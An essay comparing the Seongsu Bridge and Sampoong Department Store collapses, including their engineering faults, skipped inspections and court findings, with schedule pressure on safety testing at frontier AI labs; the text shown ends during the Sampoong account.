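# What the Sampoong, Seongsu and Sewol disasters show about schedule pressure in AI labs

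## Schedule pressure and how buildings, ships and AI models are approved

The Sampoong Department Store in Seoul opened on 1 December 1989, one day after officials approved it for provisional use and almost eight months before its completion inspection, according to *Lessons from Collapse of Sampoong Department Store* (정, 2005). 정 (Lan Chung in English publications) was one of the eight experts whom prosecutors asked to find the causes of the store's collapse, which killed 502 people in June 1995. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers had days to evaluate OpenAI's new o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* also covered the report. No comparable disaster has followed the release of o3.

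Schedule pressure is pressure to finish by a date, or faster than a rival, that is strong enough to change how people do or check the work. For example, someone might drop a test, start on a floor before the drawings for the next one exist, or sign for work without looking at it. An ordinary deadline does not count if a builder can meet it without weakening the checks, such as by hiring a second crew.

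South Korea is a good place to study this because three disasters there led to detailed official investigations: the 1994 collapse of the Seongsu Bridge, which killed 32 people, the Sampoong collapse eight months later, and the 2014 sinking of the ferry Sewol, which left 304 people dead or missing. The other side of the comparison is the companies that build frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the most capable level at the time.

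### Korea's growth years

After the Korean War of 1950–53, South Korea's income per head was under 100 dollars and 97 per cent of its roads were unpaved. Park Chung-hee, who took power in a military coup in 1961, put the state in charge of growth. His government restricted imports to protect young domestic firms and held interest rates down to steer cheap credit to favoured industries, according to K-Developedia's *Export Promotion and Korea’s Government-Led Industrialization (1960s–1970s)*. Manufacturing output grew by 17 per cent a year in the 1960s and 16 per cent in the 1970s. In the three decades to 1990, the country's mix of jobs changed about as much as Britain's had in nearly two centuries.

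Park set numerical targets with deadlines, including one of 10 billion dollars of exports a year. Exports rose from 100 million dollars in 1964 to reach that target in 1977, three years early, according to The Korea Daily's *The highs and lows of Korea’s ppalli ppalli culture*. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says he apparently rewarded companies that finished construction ahead of schedule.

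The South Korean government built the Seoul–Busan expressway in two years and five months, although the World Bank's lending arm had advised that the economy was not ready for such a road, 428 kilometres long and much of it through mountains. To save money and meet the deadline, planners set low design standards and crews worked day and night. One tunnel caved in 13 times, and 77 workers died. K-Developedia's *Korea's Expressway Evolution* also attributes many later traffic accidents, and costly rebuilding in the 1990s and 2000s, to the low standards. But the road immediately cut the journey from 15 hours to five, and people called it a miracle. The benefits of building quickly came in the first year, while much of the expense came twenty years later, under a different government.

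Builders in these decades worked in a closed market. The state had frozen builders' licences and kept public construction contracts closed to foreign firms until January 1997, according to Moon and Kim's *Market effects analysis of when lowering the threshold value of construction services*. Penn State's *Sampoong Department Store* concludes that in the boom around the 1988 Seoul Olympics Korean firms had more contracts than they could handle, and that supervision grew lax. UNC Charlotte's *Sampoong Superstore* also blames protection from competition, but for making firms complacent rather than overloaded. Neither page is strong evidence, since both rely on one popular book about building failures and Penn State's gives the wrong month for the Sampoong collapse. Moon and Kim also report that ten years after the market opened, no foreign contractor had come in and won a building job, so letting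 foreign firms in during the 1980s might not have eased the overload.

Targets, rewards for early completion and frozen licences are more plausible causes of the disasters than *ppalli-ppalli* ("quickly, quickly"), the Korean habit of speed, because people chose those policies and could have chosen differently. The habit cannot explain why one building fell and its neighbour stood, since the same culture built both. Accounts of the habit are also inconsistent, which makes it a weak explanation. The journalism professor Kang Jun-man dates it to the development plans of the 1960s, while others trace it to the fifteenth century, when King Sejong complained that his people rushed everything and so lacked precision. Yet some foreign visitors in the early 1900s called Koreans lazy. President Kim Young-sam came close to blaming policy when he told the country after the Seongsu collapse that it had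 pursued "quantity over quality" (*Bridge collapse lays bare dark side of 'Han River miracle'*, The Korea Herald, 2023).

### How a building or a ship wins approval

The checks on a building begin with its design. A structural engineer works out the load on each floor and column, and how much concrete and steel will carry it. In Korea, an architect has usually turned those calculations into drawings, and a public office has then granted or refused the permit. A structure's safety margin is the gap between the load it can bear and the load it faces. The term is also used for hazards other than weight. A floor that can hold 1,000 kilograms per square metre and carries 600 has a margin of 400, and an owner who moves heavy kitchens onto it reduces that margin without altering the structure.

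As 정 points out, the structural calculation starts at the roof and runs down to the foundations, because that is the way weight travels. The builder starts at the bottom, so all the drawings have to be complete before anyone pours the basement. A later change to the top floor comes too late for the columns underneath.

During construction, a supervisor compares the work with the drawings. Good practice includes hold points, where work must stop until a named person with authority signs off. The standard example is reinforcing steel, because nobody can see the bars once concrete covers them.

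When the builder has finished, officials inspect the whole building and certify it for use. Provisional use is temporary permission to open before that inspection. After-the-fact approval is official permission for work or a change that somebody has already carried out. It takes away most of the officials' power, because refusing means ordering the owner to tear something out.

The next stage is inspection while a structure is in use. Under a 1995 Korean law, experts from outside government regularly inspect structures at least ten years old. The law sorts structures into three classes by size, and The Korea Herald reports that the largest, such as the bridges over Seoul's Han River, get a thorough safety diagnosis every four to six years.

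A ship goes through much the same sequence under other names. The country that registers it is responsible for its safety, but most countries hand the technical work to a classification society, a private body that approves the plans, sends surveyors to the shipyard, checks the finished vessel's stability and issues certificates. This is delegated inspection, meaning safety checks that the state hands to a private body, often one that the inspected industry pays or runs. Surveyors inspect the ship again at fixed intervals. Someone can also stop a ferry at the quay before every sailing, a check that buildings don't have.

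Checks that repeat so often can weaken without anyone deciding to drop them. In normalization of deviance, a departure from the standard becomes the accepted standard because nothing bad has happened yet. After an overloaded ferry has arrived safely a hundred times, its crew thinks of the overload as a normal load. Checks can also fail through regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense, with or without bribery. At Sampoong, twelve local building officials were guilty of taking as much as $17,000 in bribes for approving changes and issuing the provisional-use certificate, according to UNC Charlotte.

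### How an AI model reaches the public

Developers train a frontier model and then find out what it can do, rather than designing its abilities one by one, so there are no drawings for an official to approve. Testing therefore has to catch problems that a design review might catch in a building. The release cycle is the series of steps from training to public use and beyond.

| Step | What happens | Who can stop it |
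|---|---|---|
| Training | Computers adjust the model's internal numbers on very large amounts of data | The developer |
| Pre-release evaluation | Staff, sometimes with outside evaluators, test for dangerous abilities and behaviour | The developer; outside evaluators can object |
| System card | The developer writes a report on the tests, risks and safeguards | The developer, which is also the author |
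| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff and systems use the model | The developer |
| Public release | Customers get access | The developer; in the United States no official has to sign |
| Updates | The developer changes the model or its safeguards | The developer |

These steps overlap. Testers may receive a checkpoint, an intermediate version of a model that is still being trained. Internal deployment can begin long before customers get access, and it has become an important use of the models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes how OpenAI's AI agents now speed up its research on AI.

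Every row of the right-hand column has the same entry, so what matters is who inside the company holds the power. Developers set this out in a safety framework, which contains written rules on which safeguards each dangerous ability requires before work may continue. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. In April 2025 a company spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the head of an internal Safety Advisory Group was deciding which safeguards were necessary. But a former employee told the newsletter that safety procedures were so closed off between teams that "I could never really tell what we had promised". A hold point depends on a named person, and staff cannot invoke the rule if they cannot find out what it is or who applies it.

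The system card is the part of a model's approval that outsiders see. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* lists where the training data came from (the public internet, partner companies, users and human trainers) and explains how the company taught the models to reason about its safety rules. Such reports are informative, but they are written by the company that wants to sell the model. When the testing story broke in 2025, The Decoder noted that developers had made only voluntary commitments to the American and British authorities, and that European rules requiring them to evaluate the risks of their most powerful models were still some months away.

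After release, AI developers have an advantage over builders, because a company that runs a model on its own machines can repair or withdraw it within hours. Iterative deployment, which means releasing models in steps and strengthening safeguards as problems appear in use, is therefore a more reasonable policy for software than it would be for a bridge. It works only while the developer controls the model, because a company cannot recall a model's files once it has published them for anyone to download.

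### Dates, rivals and lost sales

Pressure can come from a date, a rival or the prospect of lost revenue, and the remedies differ. Whoever sets a date can move it, so Park could have given the expressway another year. The Olympic boom may have overstretched Sampoong's builders, but the Games cannot have fixed the store's opening day, because they ended in October 1988, more than a year before it opened.

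An AI lab cannot postpone its rivals' progress. The Financial Times's sources said OpenAI's tests were short because the company wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Kahn reported that in September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. He presumably addressed the whole industry because a firm that slows down alone falls behind.

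The pressure from lost revenue is strongest once a building is already open. By the mid-1990s Sampoong was taking in more than half a million dollars a day. On the day of the collapse, engineers judged the building unsafe, but the executives, who knew how much revenue they would lose by closing for a day, kept it open. Pressure from sales also combines with pressure from competitors. One tester in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* attributed the rush over o3 to demand for the product, which reflects sales as much as competition.

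### What counts as a parallel

Most resemblances between a collapsed building and a hasty software release are worth little. An analogy is useful only if the mechanism is documented on both sides, meaning that an inquiry, a court, the organisation itself or a witness whose account others can check has shown who skipped or weakened which check, and why. Bribery does not meet this standard. The Sampoong convictions establish that it happened in Seoul, but an American developer needs no official's approval to release a model, so there is no approval to buy. Shortened testing meets the standard in part. The newspaper that reported it relied largely on unnamed sources, and OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

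The comparison also depends on the Korean cases, where the evidence of schedule pressure is often thin. The dates show that Sampoong opened before its inspection, but not why the owner wanted to open on 1 December. The chairman of the government's special investigation committee, quoted in the engineering magazine Create, blamed poor management, missing inspections and a lack of official supervision, but did not mention a deadline.

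Even careful use of the test is biased. Prosecutors could examine Sampoong's files because the building had collapsed, but few outsiders have had similar access to an AI company, so a mechanism may be at work there without anyone having proved it. The Korean record is also skewed, because prosecutors had no collapse to investigate in buildings that opened before their inspections and are still standing. Nobody knows how many of those there are.

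## The Seongsu Bridge collapse of 1994

At about 7.38 on the morning of Friday 21 October 1994, a 48-metre section of the Seongsu Bridge in Seoul broke away and fell into the Han River, about 20 metres below. Six vehicles fell with it. Thirty-two people died and 17 were injured. Twenty-nine of the dead were on one city bus, which hung on the broken edge for a moment before it fell. Nine of them were pupils at Muhak Girls' High School and its middle school, The Korea Herald reports. It was raining lightly, but there was no storm or earthquake. The bridge had carried traffic for fifteen years and was one of the newer crossings on the river.

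In July 1995 Seoul's prosecutors published the investigating engineers' findings on the collapse in a 471-page white paper. The Supreme Court's judgment of 28 November 1997 in the criminal case, reproduced on the case-law site Legal Engine, sets out the facts that the lower courts found. Several popular accounts differ from the judgment on points that matter here, including where the bad welding was done and who was maintaining the bridge.

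### How the span hung and why it fell

Seongsu was Korea's first Gerber truss bridge. In this design, a truss, which is a framework of steel members, stands on each pier and extends an arm over the water on each side. Where the collapse happened, the piers stood 120 metres apart and each arm was 36 metres long, which left a gap of 48 metres between the tips of the arms. The builder filled the gap by hanging a separate truss from the tips. Three vertical steel hangers held up each end of this suspended truss, and a pin joined each hanger to the arm above. Six hangers therefore carried the weight of the middle 48 metres and of everything driving over it.

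The courts called this a single-load-path structure, meaning that the failure of one key member, such as a hanger or a pin, leads straight to collapse. The hangers depended on their welds. To join two thick plates properly, a welder first cuts the edges at a slant on both faces so that the molten metal can reach the middle. The contractor, Dong Ah Construction, left the edges square, and the welders made a single pass along each side, which joined the plates at the surface but not in the core. Investigators X-rayed 111 of the bridge's joints and found defects in 110. The steel was 18 millimetres thick, but the weld metal had often gone in 8 millimetres or less, and in places only 2.

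Steel that easily carries a load once can still break if the load is repeated often enough, which engineers call fatigue. The unjoined core of a weld acts as a crack from the first day. Each heavy lorry stretched the hangers slightly, strain concentrated at the edge of this gap, and the crack grew by a tiny amount. When Korean engineers later tested such welds in the laboratory, resistance to repeated loading fell steeply as the unjoined depth rose from 3.9 to 14.7 millimetres. The cracks began inside the weld, where they could not be seen from the surface.

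The shape of the steel made matters worse. The drawings called for the plate around each pin to slope down gently, by 1 in 10, but the factory cut it at between 1 in 2.5 and 1 in 3, and such an abrupt change concentrates stress.

The courts also reconstructed the order in which the hangers broke. The welds failed in the three hangers at the north end of the suspended truss, between the fifth and sixth piers, and cracks spread from there into the body of each hanger. The central hanger broke first, on an unknown date. The two beside it held up that end of the span until the morning of 21 October, when the upstream hanger broke and then the downstream one. The three hangers at the south end then broke, and the whole section fell.

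So the label "single-load-path" is a little too strong, because the bridge stood for a time, perhaps hours and perhaps much longer, with one hanger already broken. The fatal cracks had started out of sight, but an inspector under the deck could presumably have found a broken hanger.

The city first gave a different explanation, announcing on 22 October that one of nine connecting pins had broken under overload and that the others had followed, according to *Collapse of the Korea Seoul Seongsu Bridge* by Kunishima, a civil engineer at the University of Tokyo. Kunishima also notes that the city spread about eight tonnes of calcium chloride on the bridge every year to control ice, which may have sped up the rusting, but attributes the collapse to the welding rather than the rust. The white paper and the courts reached the same conclusion.

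### The factory and the building site, 1977–79

Dong Ah began work on 9 April 1977 and finished on 15 October 1979. Kunishima's first lesson from the collapse is to distrust manual welding on building sites, where conditions are hard to control. The advice is sound, but the hangers are a poor example of it because, according to the judgment, Dong Ah made the trusses in its own steel factory at Bupyeong, west of Seoul, where weather and awkward access were no excuse for bad welding.

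The factory did not have enough welders, so it subcontracted part of the work to outsiders, some of whom were less skilled than its own staff. The courts found that its managers unreasonably pressed these outside welders to make the trusses faster and neglected to supervise them. This finding is the clearest evidence of schedule pressure in the case.

Besides the faulty welds, the trusses left the factory with bolt holes in the wrong place or of the wrong size. A trial fit before shipping would have exposed the bad holes at once, but nobody did one. Crews on site drilled new holes or widened the old ones, and they fastened some connections with only two to four bolts, fewer than the drawings required. Dong Ah had appointed a licensed engineer as its site representative, but he was hardly ever there. The site manager did the engineer's job as well as his own, and missed the steeply cut plates.

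Seoul's city government was the client, and its own officials supervised the work. They had at least four chances to stop it: they could check the welders' qualifications, have the welds X-rayed, insist on the trial fit and compare the finished members with the drawings. The courts found that they had done none of these properly. Each check should have been a hold point, where work stops until the check is passed, but the work continued each time. An X-ray of a single hanger would very probably have revealed the bad welding, since 110 of 111 joints turned out to be faulty.

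The drawings marked the X-shaped weld only on the lower joint of each hanger, which might have helped the defendants. The courts held that this excused nobody, because the upper joint was identical and both the job specification and the construction ministry's standard required complete welds. The courts also counted design faults among the causes, whereas the white paper found none. Kunishima argues that the design contained no error but may have required more skill than Korean builders then had.

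Kunishima adds two causes from outside the factory. The city had no sound tendering system for choosing a capable contractor, and there was a general wish to have Seoul's roads built fast and cheaply. The Korea Herald also says the work was rushed and went to the cheapest bidder. Neither account includes a document in which the city set Dong Ah a deadline, and the courts' findings do not mention one either. Thirty months was also not obviously too short for the job. The replacement bridge took 27, according to *Analysis of Event in Domestic Bridge Failures* (Kim, 2002), although its builders may not have had to rebuild from the riverbed up.

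### Fifteen years in service

The designers had allowed for 80,000 vehicles a day, none heavier than 18 tonnes. By October 1994 more than 160,000 were crossing daily, partly because a new expressway had opened the year before, and Kunishima says heavy vehicles usually weighed 24 tonnes. According to the Korea Herald, many of the heaviest came from a cement plant near the north end, whose mixer lorries weighed up to 25 tonnes and crossed every day without anyone stopping them.

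Under a common rule for welded steel, fatigue damage rises with the cube of the stress, so a 24-tonne lorry does about 2.4 times as much damage as an 18-tonne one ((24/18)³ ≈ 2.4).

Nobody at the city was in a position to notice the deviation. According to Kunishima, the city had no technical standard for maintaining the bridge, no standard for inspecting its welds, no survey of how the traffic had changed, and no money for periodic checks. Because Seoul had not measured the deviation, this was not quite normalization of deviance. The city gave detailed inspections only to bridges more than twenty years old, so Seongsu, at fifteen, had never had one.

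A 1992 survey by the Korean Society of Civil Engineers did examine the Han bridges, but it looked at a different part from the one that failed at Seongsu. It found deteriorating concrete in the underwater piers of 11 of the 17 bridges, and the city scheduled repairs for 1995. In July 1992 the New Haengju Bridge, further down the river, collapsed during construction, bringing down ten piers and about 800 metres of deck.

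The city government inspected the Seongsu Bridge itself, and the warnings it ignored came from its own staff. Some English-language accounts say that a private company called Dongbu maintained the bridge, but the judgment refers to officials of the Dongbu ("Eastern") Construction Office, a branch of the city government.

Those warnings began at least eight months before the collapse. In February 1994 a visual inspection found rust and poor welding at the pins that held the suspended truss. Prosecutors later found reports from February and April, with photographs, that the bridge's steel urgently needed repair. They also seized the Eastern office's repair log, which had three entries about abnormal welds from August onwards. Nobody strengthened the hangers, limited the traffic or closed the bridge. Kunishima writes that the office was supposed to inspect four times a year and did not do so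 adequately. A tight budget could explain too few inspections, but it does not explain why the office failed to act on the ones it made.

Drivers had complained that the bridge shook. On the evening of 20 October a taxi driver noticed a step of about 30 centimetres in the road at one of the joints. The city had put off repairs planned for that day because of the weather, but at about half past nine a crew laid a steel plate over the gap. They did not repair the steel underneath the road. By the next morning drivers could see that the plate, 1.3 metres by 2, had come loose. At around six o'clock, about an hour and a half before the collapse, one driver reported an abnormal jolt to the city, which took no emergency measures. The judges did not link the gap to the failing hangers, and by one account it was about 50 metres from where the deck gave way.

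### The trials

Within a day, prosecutors arrested five members of the Eastern office. On 25 October they arrested two officials from the city's road department, and a day later they arrested the head of the road bureau on suspicion of making and using false official documents. City officials had reported the bridge as safe without carrying out the daily checks that the reports described.

Seventeen people from Dong Ah, the Eastern office and the city's road administration stood trial. On 20 April 1995 the Seoul district court convicted 16 of them but suspended every sentence, because the defendants had already spent about six months in custody and the construction faults were fifteen years old. The judge acquitted the site manager after concluding that he had not been in a position to know about the welds.

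The appeal court was harsher. In June 1997 it convicted the site manager and sent him and the head of the factory's steel department to prison for two years. The former head of the Eastern office got 18 months. Most of the others kept suspended sentences of up to three years, and the former head of the road bureau paid a fine of five million won. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions that November.

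The Supreme Court judgment that Legal Engine reproduces concerns five of the defendants: the factory's technical director, the site manager and three of the city's construction supervisors. Their lawyers argued that no single fault had brought the bridge down, so no single person had caused the deaths. If several people act separately and nobody can show whose act did the harm, Korean law normally treats each as guilty of an attempt at most. In a negligence case, that would in effect have meant acquittal.

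The court answered that a bridge lasts only if the builder constructs it properly, officials supervise the work properly and the authorities maintain it properly. Negligence at one of these stages might not be enough to destroy the bridge, but anyone involved could easily foresee that negligence at several stages together might be. Each negligent participant was therefore jointly responsible, unless their negligence had played no part in the collapse. Joint guilt also requires a link between the defendants, and the court found one in the builders' and supervisors' shared aim of constructing a safe bridge and their communication about it.

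The lawyers also argued that the five-year time limit for prosecution had expired in the 1980s. The court replied that the offence was complete only when people died, so the limit ran from the day of the collapse. The defendants pleaded that they had not known how vulnerable this type of bridge was, but the judges thought that men with their education and experience would have known that the joints mattered.

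In a later case about toxic disinfectants for household humidifiers, the Supreme Court of Korea cited the Seongsu ruling but declined to hold several manufacturers jointly negligent merely because they had sold similar products. It held that joint negligence requires the people involved to have been in communication or jointly aware that they were breaching their duty. That is easier to show for a contractor and the officials supervising one job than for rival companies.

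### How much the hurry explains

To compare the two main explanations, faulty welds and overloading, the investigators simulated a bridge with the same faulty welds under the traffic its designers expected. It failed after 12 years, and under the real traffic it failed after 8.5. The actual bridge lasted 15, so the model underestimated its life and the figures are rough. Still, the overloading seems to have brought the collapse forward by a few years, while the welds made a collapse likely even without it. The white paper also concluded that sound welds would have withstood the real traffic, and that thorough inspection and repair would have saved even the bridge with faulty ones. The Bridge Failure Database's *Sungsu truss bridge in Seoul (Han River)* attributes the disaster to human error, citing welds that differed from the drawings and traffic far above the design load. It omits the inadequate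 maintenance, the one cause the city could still have corrected in 1994.

The evidence of schedule pressure comes from the bridge's construction. The managers at Bupyeong hurried their welders, and the welds were bad. The courts listed the hurry alongside a shortage of skilled welders and a lack of supervision, without ranking them. Because factory time costs money, a contractor that won a job with the lowest bid has a reason to rush even without a deadline. The sources don't show how much of the hurry came from low prices and how much from deadlines. A Korean university newspaper reported in 2021 that Dong Ah had dismissed a factory manager whose insistence on inspecting welds was causing delays. If true, this would be the most direct evidence of schedule pressure, but the claim surfaced more than forty years after the event, and the courts' findings do not include it.

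Evidence from other Korean construction work also suggests that lack of time was a minor cause. Kim collected 45 bridge failures in South Korea between 1974 and 2001 and traced 36 per cent of them to faults in construction and 18 per cent to maintenance. Kim also cites a survey on the causes of shoddy building, published by the state audit board in 1997. A lack of skilled workers came first with 21 per cent, while too little time accounted for 8 per cent, about the same as too little money. However, the survey covered construction in general, and respondents may have blamed unskilled workers for mistakes that a slower schedule would have prevented. Kim also quotes an engineer who thought that economic growth had increased demand for bridges faster than Korean firms could learn to build them. Seongsu fits that description well, because it was a new type of bridge made by a factory that was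 short of welders.

Schedule pressure explains almost nothing about the fifteen years between the bridge's opening and its collapse. The city had no inspection standard, little money for checks and a stack of reports that it did not act on. After the collapse the authorities hurried again, planning to repair the bridge and reopen it within three months. They dropped the plan only when the public objected. The original bridge had cost about 11.6 billion won in 1970s prices. Rebuilding it cost about 80 billion, and Kim cites an estimate that the traffic disruption in the meantime cost another 640 billion.

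The government then ordered safety inspections across the country and passed the 1995 inspection law, but the Sampoong store collapsed the next summer. The Korea Herald reports that many people suspected large-scale bribery had let the Seongsu contractor get away with such work, but prosecutors brought no bribery charges. The trials established that the city's supervisors did not check the welds properly, but did not establish why they failed to do so.

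## The Sampoong Department Store collapse of 1995

At 5.52 on the afternoon of Thursday 29 June 1995, the south wing of the Sampoong Department Store in Seoul collapsed into its basement in less than 20 seconds. The store was crowded with people buying food for the evening meal. Lan Chung (정), summarising the expert panel's white paper ten years later, gives the toll as 502 dead, six missing and 937 injured. Nguyen (2026), in *Breaking point*, includes the six missing among the 502, while The Seattle Times' *Owner Sentenced In Seoul Mall Collapse* reported 501 deaths in December 1995. No single accident in South Korea since the Korean War had killed as many people. The floors came to rest almost flat on one another, yet rescuers were still finding survivors more than two weeks later.

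Investigators first suspected a gas leak, but an explosion would have thrown debris outwards, and this building had fallen straight down. The panel worked for about four months, meeting every evening at the prosecutors' office to debate the day's findings, while engineers from the state housing corporation searched the dump that held the rubble. The materials were mostly sound. The steel was as strong as the design required, and the concrete contained enough cement and no more salt than the rules allowed, which counts against the popular story that the builders had mixed it with seawater. The foundations, which Penn State reports stood on rock, survived the collapse, as did a neighbouring block. Investigators opened up that block's floors and columns to see how the contractors had worked.

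### Floors without beams

Sampoong was a flat slab building, meaning its floors rested directly on the columns, without the beams that support the floors in most concrete buildings. The floors were 30 centimetres thick and the columns mostly stood 10.8 metres apart in both directions, so an interior column held up about 117 square metres of each floor.

All that weight passes into the column through a narrow ring of floor around the column's head. If the load on the ring is too great, the floor gives way and the column breaks through it, which engineers call punching shear. Punching shear gives less warning than bending failure, because the concrete can crack through before the steel has stretched much. The load then moves to the neighbouring columns, which may fail in turn. In Chung's account, a single bad support could bring down the whole building.

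Designers strengthen the ring by thickening the floor around the column with an extra slab of concrete called a drop panel. At Sampoong, the drop panels should have added 15 centimetres, for a total thickness of 45 centimetres. Designers also put steel bars near the top surface, because a floor sags between its columns and stretches along the top where it passes over them, and concrete is weak when stretched. The ring's strength depends on the effective depth, the distance from the centre of those top bars down to the underside of the concrete.

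A round column punches through a slab at a load of roughly V = v × π(D + d) × d, where v is the shear stress the concrete can bear, D is the column's diameter and d is the slab's effective depth. The formula uses D + d rather than D because the crack slopes outwards, so engineers measure the ring a little way out from the column.

For example, suppose a column is 60 centimetres across and v is constant. With an effective depth of 40 centimetres, (D + d) × d is 100 × 40 = 4,000. With 30 centimetres, it is 90 × 30 = 2,700. Reducing the effective depth by a quarter therefore cuts the floor's punching capacity by about a third. If the column also shrinks from 80 centimetres to 60, the figure falls from 120 × 40 = 4,800 to 2,700, a loss of 44 per cent. A real calculation would also allow for nearby openings and for the bending that the floor passes into the column, both of which would lower the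 capacity further.

The depths in this example are close to the real ones. The top bars should have been 4 to 5 centimetres below the surface, but the panel found them at 7 to 10 centimetres around several columns. Many drop panels were about 5 centimetres too thin, and at one column under the roof the builders left out the drop panel. The bars sank because the small steel stools meant to hold them up were badly made, and because workers walked on them while laying pipes and pouring concrete. A supervisor with a tape measure could have found the problem in minutes, before the concrete went in.

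Elsewhere the builders had poured the drop panel first and the floor above it much later. The two layers separated along a smooth surface in the collapse, so they had not been acting as one piece. Chung traces the fault to formwork, the moulds that hold wet concrete. The builders had apparently put up the moulds for the columns and the floor together, and when they filled the columns, concrete spilled into the drop panels and hardened there. He explains that Korean firms avoided doing the two jobs separately because that took longer and cost more. This is the panel's most direct link between saving time and a structural weakness, although it describes a common industry practice rather than an order from Sampoong's owner.

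### Building from unfinished drawings

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 March 1987 | The owner hires architects to design the store and supervise the work |
| 21 July 1987 | Officials grant the building permit |
| November 1987 – November 1988 | Builders put up the concrete frame |
| 15 December 1988 | Architects add a rubbish chute, which requires cutting through the floors |
| December 1988 – January 1990 | Engineers draw up the electrical work |
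| 27 November 1989 | Officials approve the first change of use |
| 30 November 1989 | Officials approve provisional use |
| 1 December 1989 | The store opens |
| 9 March and 24 April 1990 | Officials approve two more changes of use |
| 27 July 1990 | The building passes its completion inspection |

Work began without a full set of drawings. People who had worked on the site told the panel that crews built the basement, waited for the ground-floor drawings, built the ground floor and then waited again.

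The structural calculations ran to 215 pages. The first 75 were the original set, and the other 140 arrived on 20 separate dates from 4 November 1987, in the month work on the frame began, to 17 August 1989, nine months after it ended. Chung concludes that either the first design was rushed or people kept asking for changes to it. The dates fit both explanations, but only the first involves schedule pressure.

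The structural engineer often learned of changes by telephone or from a memo, and the architects' drawings disagreed with the engineer's calculations in many places. The worst discrepancy was in the eight columns around the escalators. The first design had two sets of escalators on each floor, and in the calculations each column was 80 centimetres in diameter with 16 steel bars. When the architects replaced the two sets with a single one in a different position, they drew the same columns on the fourth and fifth storeys at 60 centimetres with eight bars. That cut the concrete in each column by 44 per cent and the steel by half, and the panel found no calculation to justify it. These columns included 5E and 5F, where the panel believes the collapse began.

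The drawings for pipes, ducts and wiring also came late. Normally a builder leaves openings for these when pouring the concrete and adds steel around the edges. At Sampoong, crews cut the openings out of finished floors and walls. To make room for the rubbish chute and some toilet pipes, they cut the floors away from the wall of one lift shaft along 2.3 metres on the upper storeys and about 3 metres on the ground floor, so the wall no longer supported them there. The bay there was already wider than the others. For a restaurant's kitchen duct, they removed 98 centimetres of a 160-centimetre wall that supported the roof.

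In the surviving block, workers had chipped away 5 or 6 centimetres of the floor, in places down to the steel, to lay granite and cable ducts. They had also hacked a hole more than 18 centimetres deep in a column and welded a fire shutter to its bars. The panel thought the same had probably happened in the wing that fell, but could not check.

### From skating rink to restaurants

In the plans that officials first approved, the fifth floor was a roller-skating rink. The owner, Lee Joon, chose a rink because zoning rules limited how many floors a department store could trade on, according to Nguyen. The structural engineer designed the floor for a total load of 1,040 kilograms per square metre, of which 800 was the weight of the floor and its finishes and 240 was the allowance for skaters and everything else.

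Lee then converted the floor to restaurants, with large refrigerators, brick walls, heated floors for customers to sit on and 15 centimetres of concrete under the kitchens. The panel estimated the extra load at 360 kilograms per square metre or more, one and a half times the entire allowance for people and their belongings. The concrete alone weighs roughly that much. Over a full bay, the extra load would add about 42 tonnes to a single column. Nobody redid the structural calculations for the floor, and it kept the same steel as the three floors below, which were designed for ordinary shopping.

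Penn State's claim that the heated floors added four feet (1.2 metres) to the thickness of the slab cannot be right, because concrete that thick would weigh nearly 3,000 kilograms per square metre, about eight times the panel's figure.

The roof was overloaded as well. The drawings specified a gentle slope for rainwater but not how to make it, so the builders made it by pouring extra concrete. On this concrete, crews then set the air-conditioning system's three cooling towers, which weighed 45 tonnes in total and which the engineer's calculations had left out. Crews later moved the towers without fully dismantling them, which damaged the roof further. Nguyen and Penn State date the move to 1993 and say crews dragged the towers on rollers after neighbours complained about the noise. Chung dates it to between July and December 1989, the months around the store's opening. Unless the towers were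 moved twice, his date is probably the better one, because it comes from the panel's chronology.

| | Calculated or drawn | Found by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Load on the fifth floor | 1,040 kg per square metre | at least 1,400 |
| Concrete finish on the roof | 90 kg per square metre | about 345 |
| Cooling towers | no allowance | at least 400 kg per square metre |
| Columns around the original escalators, fourth and fifth storeys | 80 cm, 16 bars | 60 cm, 8 bars |
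| Depth of the top bars below the surface | 4–5 cm | 7–10 cm |
| Floor and drop panel together | 45 cm | often about 40 cm, and 30 cm at one roof column |

Engineers' formulas give different answers about whether these faults should have brought the building down. In *Lessons from the Sampoong department store collapse*, Gardner, Huh and Chung (2002) calculated how much each fault had contributed, using the American concrete code of 1989, the British code of 1985 and a method of Gardner's from 1996. The British code and Gardner's method both give a high probability of collapse, but the American code does not predict it. This is probably because the American formula for punching left out the amount of steel in the floor, which the British one included. An inspector who relied on the American code could therefore have measured everything correctly and still been too confident that the building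 was safe.

### Approval in the last week

The approval of 27 November 1989 covered the change of use and about 2,000 square metres of extra floor area. It came after the fact, when the frame had been complete for a year and the store was due to open in four days. An official who had seen the restaurant plans in the summer of 1988 could have asked for a thicker fifth floor or stronger columns, which would have required some redrawing. By late November 1989 the remedy was to remove the restaurants or strengthen the building from below, and either would have delayed the opening.

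The officials could still have asked for the structural calculation for the new use, and would have learned that there wasn't one. Even if they were in no position to order demolition, they could have refused to approve the change until an engineer had done the calculation. Instead they approved it, and three days later they granted provisional use.

Penn State says the first provisional permit ran until 27 February 1990, and the word "first" suggests that the owner may have renewed it. Two more changes of use were approved in March and April, months after customers began using the building. By the completion inspection in July, granite covered the chipped floors and concrete hid the sunken bars, so even a careful inspector would have missed most of the faults, though the restaurants and cooling towers were in plain view.

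Applying for approval earlier may not have made much difference at Sampoong because of the bribery. The 12 convicted officials would presumably have taken bribes to approve the plans in 1988 as readily as in 1989. Early applications would have protected the public only if somebody honest, such as the structural engineer, had seen the plans while the floor could still be changed.

One such objection may have come from Woosung, the original contractor. Pages from Penn State and UNC Charlotte both say that Woosung resisted changes including the fifth floor, and that Sampoong then had its own construction company finish the building. If so, the owner removed the one participant who had pushed back. However, both pages take the story from the same popular book, and Chung does not mention the episode.

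### The decision to stay open

Cracks had appeared in the store by April 1995. Chung also describes web-shaped cracks around the columns, floors that sagged quickly and noises like breaking ice. The staff who ran the building had little or no structural training, and none of the engineers who dealt with it recognised the danger. According to UNC Charlotte, the store passed a regular safety inspection in June, a few days before the worst signs appeared.

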